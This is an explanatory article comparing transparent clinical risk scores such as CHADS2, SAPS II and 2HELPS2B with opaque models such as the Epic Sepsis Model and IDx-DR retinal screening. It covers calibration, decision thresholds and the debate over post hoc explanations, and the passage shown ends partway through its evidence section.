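# Transparent clinical risk models that clinicians can check against their own judgement

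## What a clinical risk model does and what there is to check

A clinical risk model is a formula that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of a particular outcome. The outcome may be a condition the patient already has, such as a cancer that surgery has yet to confirm, or an event within a stated period, such as a stroke within the year or death before leaving hospital. Clinicians use these models to help decide who needs a drug, a further test or closer monitoring. Some models are short enough to work out on paper, while others run inside a hospital's record system, where nobody at the bedside can follow the calculation. A model is transparent if a clinician can follow its whole calculation and so compare it with their own reasoning before relying on the result.

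### From findings to a decision

A 78-year-old woman has high blood pressure, diabetes and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. Her doctor wants to know how likely a stroke is, because the drugs that prevent clots also cause bleeding. One tool for this is CHADS2, which Brian Gage and colleagues introduced in *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (2001). It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, age of 75 or over and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief episode with the symptoms of a stroke). The woman scores 3, and the doctor looks up the stroke risk for that score in a table.

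| CHADS2 score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes per 100 patients per year | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 |

These rates come from 1,733 older Americans with atrial fibrillation who left hospital without a prescription for warfarin, a drug that prevents clots. Only 94 of them returned to hospital with a stroke, so the rates are less precise than they look. For a score of 6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.5 to 27.4.

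To decide whether a stroke risk of about 6% a year justifies the drug, the doctor has to compare it with a decision threshold, the risk above which a clinician would act. Suppose the woman and her doctor would accept the danger of bleeding once her yearly risk of stroke passes 5%. Her risk is above that threshold, so the drug makes sense for her. If her score were one point lower, her risk would be below it.

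The threshold comes from weighing harms against benefits, and no amount of patient data can supply it alone. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through the arithmetic for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. By their rough figures, 5 in 100 women who have an unnecessary operation for a benign tumour suffer severe harm. Among women with cancer, severe illness or death follows in 95 of 100 if doctors miss it and in 15 of 100 if they find it, a benefit of 80. At the threshold t, the expected harm of operating equals the expected benefit:

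(1 − t) × 5 = t × 80, so t = 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

People weigh the same outcomes differently. A threshold of 10% is commonly recommended for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians in several countries, when asked, gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. There can also be more than one threshold. Pauker and Kassirer, who brought this way of thinking into medicine with *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test between them.

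### Where bedside scores come from

CHADS2 is a point score, a transparent model that adds small whole numbers for a few findings and uses a table to convert the total into a risk. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) cites a 1928 score for predicting which prisoners would break parole and describes several ways people have built such scores since. Experts built CHADS2 by hand, merging two existing schemes and choosing the points themselves. Patient data were used afterwards to estimate the risk for each total.

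SAPS II estimates an intensive care patient's chance of dying in hospital. It is older than CHADS2 but is based more on data. Jean-Roger Le Gall and colleagues presented it in *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)* (1993), using data from 13,152 patients in 137 intensive care units in 12 countries. It has 17 variables, including age, type of admission and 12 physiological measurements. The developers used logistic regression to give each range of each variable a weight, then multiplied the weights by ten and rounded them to whole numbers.

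Rounding a well-fitted formula can make it fit badly. Ustun and Rudin therefore had a computer search directly among scores with small whole-number points for the one that best fits the data. In 2017, Struck, Ustun and colleagues used this method to build 2HELPS2B, a six-item score for the risk of seizures, in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*. The score looks much like CHADS2, but its points came from the computer search.

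### Ranking patients and stating their risk

A risk model can be good or bad in two separate ways. The first is discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients by risk. Suppose five patients are being observed for seizures, and two go on to have one. The model had estimated their risks at 60% and 30%, and the other three patients' risks at 40%, 20% and 10%. Pairing each patient who had a seizure with each who did not makes six pairs. The patient who had the seizure was given the higher risk in every pair except the one with 30% and 40%. That is five pairs out of six, or 0.83. This proportion is called the AUC, or "area under the curve", after a graph that gives the same number. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In its first test, CHADS2 had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.68 and 0.74 for the two schemes it was based on.

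Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of the patients given a risk of 27%, about 27% should have the outcome. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Here are two invented models applied to the same 300 people.

| Group | Risk by model A | Risk by model B | Deaths observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients | 5% | 10% | 5 |
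| 100 patients | 15% | 30% | 15 |
| 100 patients | 40% | 80% | 40 |

Both models rank the groups in the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.74 (counting ties as half). But every risk model B predicts is twice the true risk. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, they treat 100 patients using model A and 200 using model B, and half of those 200 have a true risk of 15%.

A model can rank patients slightly better than another and still be a worse guide to treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test on 2 million patients of two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.776 for NICE Framingham and 0.771 for QRISK2, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared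 with 110 for QRISK2.

SAPS II also now overestimates the risk of death. Granholm, Møller and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Performance of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS) II*, applied it to 1,034 patients admitted to intensive care in 2013 and 2014. Its AUC was still 0.80, down from 0.86 in the original validation. But the 1993 formula gave a patient with a score of 50 a 46.1% risk of death, and refitting it to the newer patients lowered that to 26.6%. They attribute the gap mainly to better intensive care. In a larger European study, *Determinants of the calibration of SAPS II and SAPS 3 mortality scores*, SAPS II predicted 1,568 deaths and 1,194 occurred, with the worst errors among patients at intermediate and high risk.

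Anyone can read the SAPS II formula, but doing so would not have exposed this fault. Following a single patient would not have exposed it either, because one patient surviving a 46% predicted risk of death is no evidence against the estimate. Checking whether a model is well calibrated requires outcomes from many patients, whether the model is transparent or opaque.

### Transparent and opaque models

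An opaque model, often called a black box, is one that a clinician cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) writes that a model may be opaque because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. Publishing the formula may be enough to make a proprietary model transparent, but it doesn't make a very complex one easier to follow.

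The Epic Sepsis Model has been opaque through both secrecy and complexity. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1 was a form of logistic regression, the same type of formula as SAPS II. It was opaque because Epic kept the formula secret. Version 2, from 2022, is also proprietary, but it adds up the output of many decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it, so a clinician could make little sense of it even with the full code.

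An opaque model can still perform well. Across four American health systems and 227,091 hospital visits, version 2 of Epic's sepsis model had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 and outperformed version 1 at every site. The added complexity may not explain all of the improvement, since Epic had also corrected known design faults and each site had tuned the new version to its own patients. Even with version 2, when Wong and colleagues set the alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

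Transparency also comes in degrees. Ordish and Hall (2020), in *Black box medicine and transparency*, point out that the same model may be clear to some readers but not others, and that even a simple type of model becomes impossible to hold in mind once it has hundreds of variables. They also distinguish between understanding a whole model and understanding what mattered in one prediction, which someone can do without understanding the rest of the model.

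A post hoc explanation is a separate account, produced after the fact, of why an opaque model gave its output. Often it is a second, simpler model fitted to imitate the first. Rudin objects that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, it could replace it. It can also reproduce the original's output using different reasoning. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation that used race could reproduce many of the predictions, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the original used race too.

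### Inputs, model and estimate

A clinician with a risk estimate can check whether the inputs are right for this patient, whether the model's logic makes medical sense, and whether the estimate fits the patient given the facts that the model leaves out.

| | Inputs | Model | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent model | All visible; the clinician can correct one and see its effect | Readable in full | The clinician can see which facts are missing |
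| Opaque model | Open to checking only if the owner lists them; their effect stays hidden | Not readable; only test results are available | The clinician often cannot tell whether a fact already counts |
| Opaque model with post hoc explanation | May draw attention to a wrong entry | An approximate account, possibly unfaithful | A hint of what counted, with the same doubt attached |

Input errors are common and can change a decision. If the 78-year-old woman once had a transient ischaemic attack that is missing from her record, her true score is 5 and her yearly risk is 12.5%, more than double the first figure. If the entry for high blood pressure is a mistake, her score is 2 and her risk falls below the 5% threshold. With five items on the page, her doctor can check each one in a minute. Longer lists are harder to check. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use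 to predict re-offending, which needs more than 130 entries. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, and the errors are independent, about 73% of completed forms will have at least one, compared with about 6% for a six-item score.

Checking the model means asking whether each finding pushes the risk in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount. For example, version 1 of the Epic model included antibiotics among its predictors, which Wong and colleagues list among the likely reasons for its poor performance. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a high score could partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion. A clinician with the list of variables and weights could have raised this before the model went live. Weights need careful reading, though, because each one depends on the others. Ordish and Hall borrow an example from house prices, where an extra room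 can lower the predicted price in a formula that already counts floor area, because it means smaller rooms. An odd-looking weight is therefore worth questioning, but it may be correct.

The estimate needs its own check because no model includes everything. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. CHADS2 is easier to judge because doctors can find out which patients its rates come from. Those patients' atrial fibrillation was not due to rheumatic heart disease, so a doctor whose patient has that disease knows that the table may not apply. With an opaque model, a doctor who notices something worrying may not know whether the estimate already reflects it. Raising the estimate may count the same fact twice, and leaving it alone may ignore the fact. A transparent model shows whether the fact is included, but not how far to change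 the estimate. Research comparing statistical formulas with clinical judgement gives reason for caution about changing it at all.

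## Deciding whether a prediction should support a clinician or stand alone

In decision support, a clinician considers a model's estimate along with whatever else they know, then decides what to do. In automated prediction, the model's output determines the next step, such as a referral to a specialist, and nobody reviews the case first, so a clinician has no chance to adjust the estimate. The same formula can serve both purposes. For example, a hospital could show a seizure risk to a neurologist or have software end monitoring whenever the risk falls below 5%.

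Most clinical risk models in use are meant to support clinicians. Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed papers on 130 tools that were in clinical use or at least publicly available, and 93% of the tools were intended for clinicians (*Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*). About half of the tools gave a label such as "high risk", with or without a number. A label requires a threshold, and only 35 of the papers explained how the developers had chosen it. In 17 of those, the choice was arbitrary. A tool that gives a label partly automates the decision, even if a clinician makes the final one, because its developers have already decided how much risk counts as high.

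### An autonomous test for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. People may have no symptoms even when their sight is in danger, and treatment works best early, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations for people with diabetes. Many people miss these examinations. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which detects the disease from photographs of the retina. It was the first system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

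Clinic staff take four photographs, and one algorithm checks whether they are good enough to use. Separate detectors then look for typical signs of the disease, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their outputs and classifies the patient as either having more than mild disease and needing a specialist, or not. Most of the detectors are neural networks, which learn from examples and contain too many numbers for anyone to follow. A doctor can therefore know what kinds of damage the system looks for but cannot trace how it reached a result.

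*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR in ten primary care offices on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The offices' own staff took the photographs for IDx-DR after four hours of training. Certified photographers also took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes, which a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded to provide the reference answer. The counts below cover the 819 people with a usable result from both IDx-DR and the reading centre.

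| | More than mild disease (reading centre) | Mild or no disease (reading centre) |
|---|---|---|
| System detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| System did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the system's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) was 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets set before the trial, 85% and 82.5%, although the lower bound of the confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8%. The system rejected the photographs of 33 people, and 40 others lacked a full grading from the reading centre. Counting all 40 against the system would lower its sensitivity to 80.7%. At least one author worked for IDx, the system's maker.

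The reference answer was imperfect too. A cross-sectional scan of the retina found swelling at its centre in 19 people, but the reading centre had seen this in the photographs of only six. IDx-DR gave 16 of the 19 a positive result. Still, an error in this task can be checked in the individual patient, since an eye specialist could examine any of the 25 people the system missed and find the disease.

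A system working alone can also miss conditions it wasn't designed to detect. The reading centre noticed an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people. IDx-DR gave six of them a negative result, so it would not have referred them to anyone who might have noticed it. But the realistic alternative to such a system is often worse than a careful specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of diabetic retinopathy cases by the same standard. Many patients have no examination at all. In a randomised trial described in Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, every young person offered an AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way.

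Three such systems now have FDA clearance: IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), EyeArt and AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports sensitivities of 92% to 93% and specificities of 89% to 94% for AEYE-DS, which the researchers' company makes. In Europe, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union* counted 13 certified autonomous or semi-autonomous systems in October 2025. The American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026) accepts FDA-approved systems for screening if patients who need a full examination can get one promptly. It adds that the benefits and best use of such screening are not yet fully known.

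AI screening reached fewer than 5% of diabetic patients in an American analysis covering 2019 to 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues put the two older systems' share of all American screenings below 0.1%, though they have a commercial reason to stress their competitors' limits.

Good results for one system are also weak evidence that another will perform well. Retinal Physician describes a test of eight European-certified systems on about 200,000 visits to a London screening programme. Sensitivity for disease that needed a referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. Among visits with no sign of retinopathy, the false-alarm rate ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. English researchers have evaluated these systems as a filter, with human graders checking every positive result and a sample of the negative ones. So the same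 technology can work alone in an American doctor's office and alongside human graders in a national programme.

### Why one patient cannot prove a risk wrong

As with SAPS II, one patient's outcome cannot show that an estimated seizure risk was wrong. A 27% risk from a score such as 2HELPS2B is consistent with the patient either having a seizure or not having one. A further test might justify a different estimate, but it would not show that 27% was wrong given what the doctors knew at the time.

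One patient's outcome is weak evidence about whether a risk estimate is right. Suppose the model estimates a 27% risk of seizure, but the true risk is 54%. A seizure is twice as likely at 54% as at 27%, so seeing one favours the higher figure by only two to one, while seeing none favours the lower figure by 73 to 46, or about 1.6 to one. Among 100 patients with a true risk of 27%, there would usually be 18 to 36 seizures, so 54 would be strong evidence of a fault in the model.

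Predicting death in intensive care has the same problem and a further one. If doctors respond to a high estimate by treating the patient more aggressively, and the patient survives because of it, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

A tool can be accurate overall and still leave the prediction for one patient uncertain. Gray and colleagues warn that a tool's high accuracy can reassure clinicians too much, and 68 of the tools in their review gave a probability with no further indication of uncertainty. In the largest AEYE-DS trial, the system had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%, but only 12% of participants had the disease, so 60% of the people it flagged had it. In eye screening, a specialist can examine the people flagged and find out which of them have the disease, but no examination can show which patients with a 27% risk of a seizure will have one.

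A clinician can check a risk estimate for an individual patient only by examining the inputs and the model's reasoning. Tests on earlier patients can't show whether this patient's record is wrong or missing something important.

### The case for visible reasons

Rudin argues for using transparent models in high-stakes decisions, partly because a decision-maker may know things that the database does not contain. For example, a patient's family may tell the doctor that the patient stopped taking an epilepsy drug two days ago. If the doctor can see that missed doses are not among the six items in a seizure score, it is clear that the score does not already include this information. With an opaque model, this might not be clear, because other entries in the record may partly stand in for the missed doses.

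Transparency also helps with input errors, because once someone finds a mistake, the clinician can see how much it affected the prediction. Rudin's example is the COMPAS form, whose 130 or more entries will probably include a mistake, but this is more an argument against long forms than against opacity. A published formula with 130 inputs would collect just as many errors, and Rudin notes that COMPAS itself would probably be interpretable if its owner released it. Hospital models often take their inputs straight from the patient's record, which avoids some typing errors but carries over any wrong diagnosis already there.

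Rudin also argues that a transparent model shows how it actually reaches its predictions. With a post hoc explanation, the user does not know where the explanation departs from the opaque model, and anyone looking for a fault has to investigate both the opaque model and the one that explains it. Rudin describes a serious fault in a neural network for reading chest X-rays, which had picked up on the word "portable" printed on the image to describe the X-ray machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word could help predict disease without being a sign of it.

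Rudin also thinks that companies have too little reason to prevent such errors, because they profit from an opaque model without necessarily answering for its individual predictions. Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally good transparent one exists. A milder proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. Rudin accepts that the ban could drive companies away from useful work if governments applied it too broadly. The effect of both proposals depends on how often a transparent model can match an opaque one, which is disputed.

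The arguments for transparent models are strongest when a clinician will read the model's reasons and has something to add. Both are usually true when a model predicts seizure risk. When a primary care office screens retinas, visible reasons could still help developers find faults, but the office has nobody to check those reasons against the photograph.

### The case for tested opaque models

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without agreeing on why it helps. Doctors have also relied on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed the theory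 to be false. On this view, a good trial is better evidence for a model or a drug than a plausible explanation of how it works.

The argument is also a moral one. Suppose 10,000 people in a screening programme have a disease, and the opaque test detects 87% of them while the transparent one detects 82%. The transparent test would miss 500 more people. Some writers have therefore called a preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to that charge. Defenders of opaque models add that clinical judgement is itself opaque, since experienced doctors often can't say exactly how they weighed a patient's age against other illnesses.

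They also warn that clinicians who can read a model's formula may mistake its associations for causes. For example, the first Epic model used antibiotic orders to help predict sepsis, but withholding antibiotics would not prevent sepsis.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue on philosophical grounds that evidence of an algorithm's reliability, which can come from outside the algorithm, is enough to justify believing its results. They also doubt that transparency could justify that belief. If someone explains an opaque algorithm with a second, interpretable one, the user needs a reason to believe that the second describes the first accurately, and a clear display does not provide one.

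That objection works well against post hoc explanations, and Rudin makes much the same complaint about them. It has little force against a point score that a doctor can add up on paper, because the score involves no second algorithm that would itself need justifying. Durán and Jongsma also claim less than their title might suggest, since they hold that reliability is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor's action, and that doctors must still deliberate about which action is desirable for the patient. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, beginning with this gap between a justified belief and a justified action.

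In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) respond to the comparison with drugs by pointing out that medicine already demands more understanding for some tools than for others. For instance, only trained specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that somebody has to control. They also see no need to choose between testing a model and understanding it. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors see in practice. Developers who can inspect a model may discard an implausible one before anyone pays for a trial.

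The comparison with drugs also fails when a clinician has to use the result. Aspirin relieves pain whether or not the doctor understands how it works, but a doctor who doesn't know what went into a 27% seizure risk will struggle to combine it with the other evidence. The comparison works better for a retinal system that operates alone, because its result leads directly to a referral and the trial tested that same use.

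Testing is also a demanding standard, and many models do not meet it. The eight retinal systems in London differed widely in performance, and SAPS II lost accuracy as care changed. Defending an opaque model as reliable therefore requires results for that version of the model, on similar patients and for the same use.

Blackman (2025) reviews arguments from both sides and concludes that the case against autonomous opaque algorithms is compelling but does not extend to all medical AI that lacks an explanation. This conclusion fits predictions of seizure and mortality risk well, but it is hard to reconcile with retinal screening, where a largely opaque system works alone and has supporting trial results. Removing the clinician removes a safeguard, but how much that matters depends on which errors the clinician could have caught.

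### Explanations added to an opaque model

Buying an opaque model and adding an explanation may not let a hospital avoid the choice. The explanation is often a list of the inputs that most affected the patient's prediction. For an image, it may be a heat map of the areas that most affected the result. Rudin gives an example of a picture of a dog for which the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

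According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) accept that explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general. They object to using them for single patients, because a clinician often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for that patient and so relies on unsupported intuition. If a heat map covers the kidney, for example, the clinician may assume that the model has recognised the kidney, when it may have responded to something else in the same place.

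Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mainly a problem with images, because a single pixel means nothing, while an entry in a health record does have a meaning. If an explanation lists a patient's glucose and body mass index, a clinician can at least consider whether those are sensible reasons for the prediction. The reply is fair, but it supports post hoc explanations least in image reading, where opaque models have a clear lead and are hardest to replace. Explanations based on health records are easier to interpret, but a transparent model may well be available for those predictions instead.

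Other defenders say an explanation can be useful without being exact. In *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar describe several kinds of explanation besides the list of important inputs. One shows the clinician earlier patients whom the model treats as similar to the current one. If the clinician disagrees that they are similar, or if the model was wrong about the earlier patients, the clinician has reason to doubt the new prediction. Another shows what change in the inputs would have altered the result. Imrie and colleagues concede that lists of important inputs can miss how inputs act together.

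The Hastings Center Report article *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a system behaves, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments can test the claim about accuracy. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* reports that explanations may raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how people present and interpret them. More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

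HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises a critique by Boris Babic and colleagues, who point out that the opaque function is still the basis for the decision, whatever the explanation shows. A plausible explanation of a seizure or mortality risk therefore can't confirm that the prediction had a sound basis.

### Questions that sort a task

Four questions help to decide whether a prediction can stand alone or should support a clinician, and how much transparency matters.

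| Question | Retinal screening | Seizure or mortality risk |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a reference answer? | Yes, from expert grading or an eye examination | Not for one patient's risk; only for many patients together |
| Is there time to check? | Yes, by referring the patient | Often, if the model is short |
| Does the clinician hold extra information? | Little that would change the reading of a photograph | Often a great deal, from the history and examination |
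| Who bears the error? | The patient; the maker may accept legal liability | The patient; the clinician makes the decision and has to defend it |

The reference answer matters most for automation, because it lets a buyer count a system's errors before trusting it to work alone. It must address the same question the clinic will use the system to answer, since an excellent record on retinopathy is not evidence that a system can detect glaucoma.

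Whether a model needs to be transparent depends mostly on whether clinicians have relevant information that it lacks. If they have none, their changes to its output are as likely to add errors as to remove them, and a well-tested opaque model may do better alone. Clinicians who regularly know something important that the model lacks need to see which factors its prediction already includes.

The seriousness of an error depends on whether it is a false alarm or a missed case, and on who bears the consequences. A false alarm in retinal screening usually leads to an unnecessary specialist visit, while a missed case can lead to blindness if nobody finds the disease in time. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability in place of the clinician, and calls the arrangement exceptional. Where clinicians remain responsible, it is unreasonable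 to hold them to account for a calculation they could not check.

The answers will sometimes conflict. A doctor whose patient is rapidly getting worse may have a lot of information that the model lacks, but only a minute to check the model's prediction against it. A minute is enough time to go through a model with six items, but not one with sixty.

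## Choosing the form of the model and what it costs in accuracy

A transparent model must take a form that a person can follow, such as a short sum or a few rules. This can reduce accuracy, because the patterns in the data may not fit that form. How much accuracy the model loses depends on the form the developers choose and the kind of data they have.

### Forms a clinician can follow

With a point score such as CHADS2, a clinician can see every finding, its points and the resulting risk at once. Rudin recommends such short models for structured data because people can hold only about five to nine things in mind. Point scores suit problems where a few findings, each present or absent, provide most of the information. They suit measurements less well because developers have to divide each one into ranges. For example, CHADS2 gives no points for age at 74 and one point at either 75 or 95.

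A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits the patient decides the prediction. Rudin's example predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. A computer search found these rules, and they predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which is much longer. A small decision tree works similarly, but each answer leads to a different next question. In both, the clinician can see which group the patient falls into. These forms suit problems where one finding matters only in combination with another, which a plain sum of points cannot express. However, a tree that sorts patients into five groups can give only five different risks, and a tiny change in one measurement may move a patient from one group to another.

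Additive models handle measurements better. They have the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + g(x₁, x₂)

where p is the predicted risk, b is a starting value and each x is a fact about the patient. Each f is a risk function, a curve showing how much that variable raises or lowers the total. The last part, g, is an optional pair term for two variables whose effects depend on each other, and a model may have several. The left side is the log-odds, a scale on which the parts can add up to any number and still convert to a risk between 0 and 100%. Ordinary logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

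Suppose a model that predicts death in hospital has a starting value of −3.0. A patient's age adds 0.8, a heart rate of 120 adds 0.6, a blood test adds 0.5, and the pair term for age and heart rate adds 0.1. The total is −1.0, which corresponds to a risk of 27%. If the heart rate was misread, and the correct value contributes −0.1 with nothing from the pair term, the total falls to −1.8 and the risk to 14%. The clinician can check whether the shape of each curve makes medical sense and see what each variable contributed to this patient's estimate.

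Statisticians have used additive models since the 1980s, usually with a smooth curve for each variable. A newer version, the Explainable Boosting Machine from Microsoft Research, builds each curve from many small decision trees. As *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) describes, each tree uses only one variable, so the trees for that variable add up to a single curve. The curve can have jumps and bends that nobody specified in advance.

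Additive models suit data with many measurements and enough patients to show the shape of each curve. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested eight kinds of model on artificial patients whose true risks were known. When trained on only 200 patients, a standard additive model had the worst calibration, with average errors of 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 to 4.0 points for a logistic regression with a correction for small samples. Additive models also lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many variables acting together, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). Adding terms for pairs of variables helps, but 30 variables make 435 possible pairs, too many for a clinician to review.

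A model can also compare the patient with past cases. If 27 of the 100 most similar earlier patients had a seizure, the estimate is 27%. The clinician can look up those patients and judge whether they resemble this one. Some opaque models also display similar patients, but only as an explanation added after the model has produced its estimate. The weak point of comparing cases is the definition of similarity. Someone has to decide how many years' difference in age counts as much as an earlier stroke, and with dozens of variables the closest patients overall may differ in the one respect that matters. Rudin suggests reasoning from cases for complex problems, where it may be easier to recognise an example than to write a rule.

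### Turning images and waveforms into findings

Most of these forms need inputs that are meaningful on their own, and a single pixel or voltage is not. An EEG (electroencephalogram) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. With 20 electrodes each taking 200 readings a second, an hour of recording contains about 14 million numbers. A warning pattern may appear at any moment and under any electrode, so giving a single reading its own points or curve makes no sense. Neural networks can learn to detect such patterns wherever they occur, but they are opaque.

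One solution is for a person to turn the recording into named findings first. For the seizure score 2HELPS2B, a trained reader notes whether the EEG contains, for example, sharp waves that repeat at regular intervals on one side of the brain, and the score adds points for those findings. Its consistency depends on readers naming the findings consistently. The readers who contributed to its research database all held a certificate in a standard terminology for EEGs in critical care.

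Another model can identify the findings instead, as the detectors in IDx-DR do for signs of diabetic eye disease. If a point score then combined the detectors' outputs, a doctor could check each finding against the retinal photograph without knowing how the model detected it. Only the final step would be transparent, though, and the score would treat any sign the detectors missed as absent.

A model that uses only named findings also loses any other information in the image. RETFound is a neural network trained on 1.6 million retinal photographs and then adapted to particular tasks. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, report that it can predict heart attacks, heart failure and strokes from the retina alone. No list of signs of diabetic eye disease would support those predictions. The predictions are weak so far, with AUCs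 of 0.58 to 0.64, but they show that an image can contain information that such a list leaves out.

### The evidence up to 2019

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and transparency necessarily conflict, arguing that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data are structured and the variables meaningful. Rudin also objects to testing methods on a fixed data set, because developers who understand a model can use it to find mistakes in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while correcting and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains. This is a good reason to start with a transparent model but a weaker reason to keep it, since the team could then fit an opaque model to the corrected data.

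In medicine, the best-known early test was a 2019 review by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression*. It covered 71 studies and 282 comparisons between the two methods. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero, with a margin of error of roughly 0.03 either way for a typical model. Machine learning's apparent advantage came from the 137 comparisons with a higher risk of bias, where it was ahead by an amount that would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. A later review of cancer models, *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, describes the result more cautiously, as inconclusive evidence that machine learning was superior.

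In the same year, Struck, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) compared three methods on 7,716 EEG recordings from three American hospitals in *Comparison of machine learning models for seizure prediction in hospitalized patients*. The methods were a neural network, an elastic net (a logistic regression that shrinks its weights to avoid fitting chance patterns) and RiskSLIM, the computer search that had produced 2HELPS2B. They fitted the models to 60% of the recordings, and RiskSLIM arrived at the same six items and points as before. The three models gave similar results for the remaining 3,087 patients.

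| | Neural network | Elastic net | 2HELPS2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Average calibration error | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Share of patients given a risk below 5% | 38% | 31% | 43% |
| Share of those patients who had no seizure | 97% | 97% | 97% |

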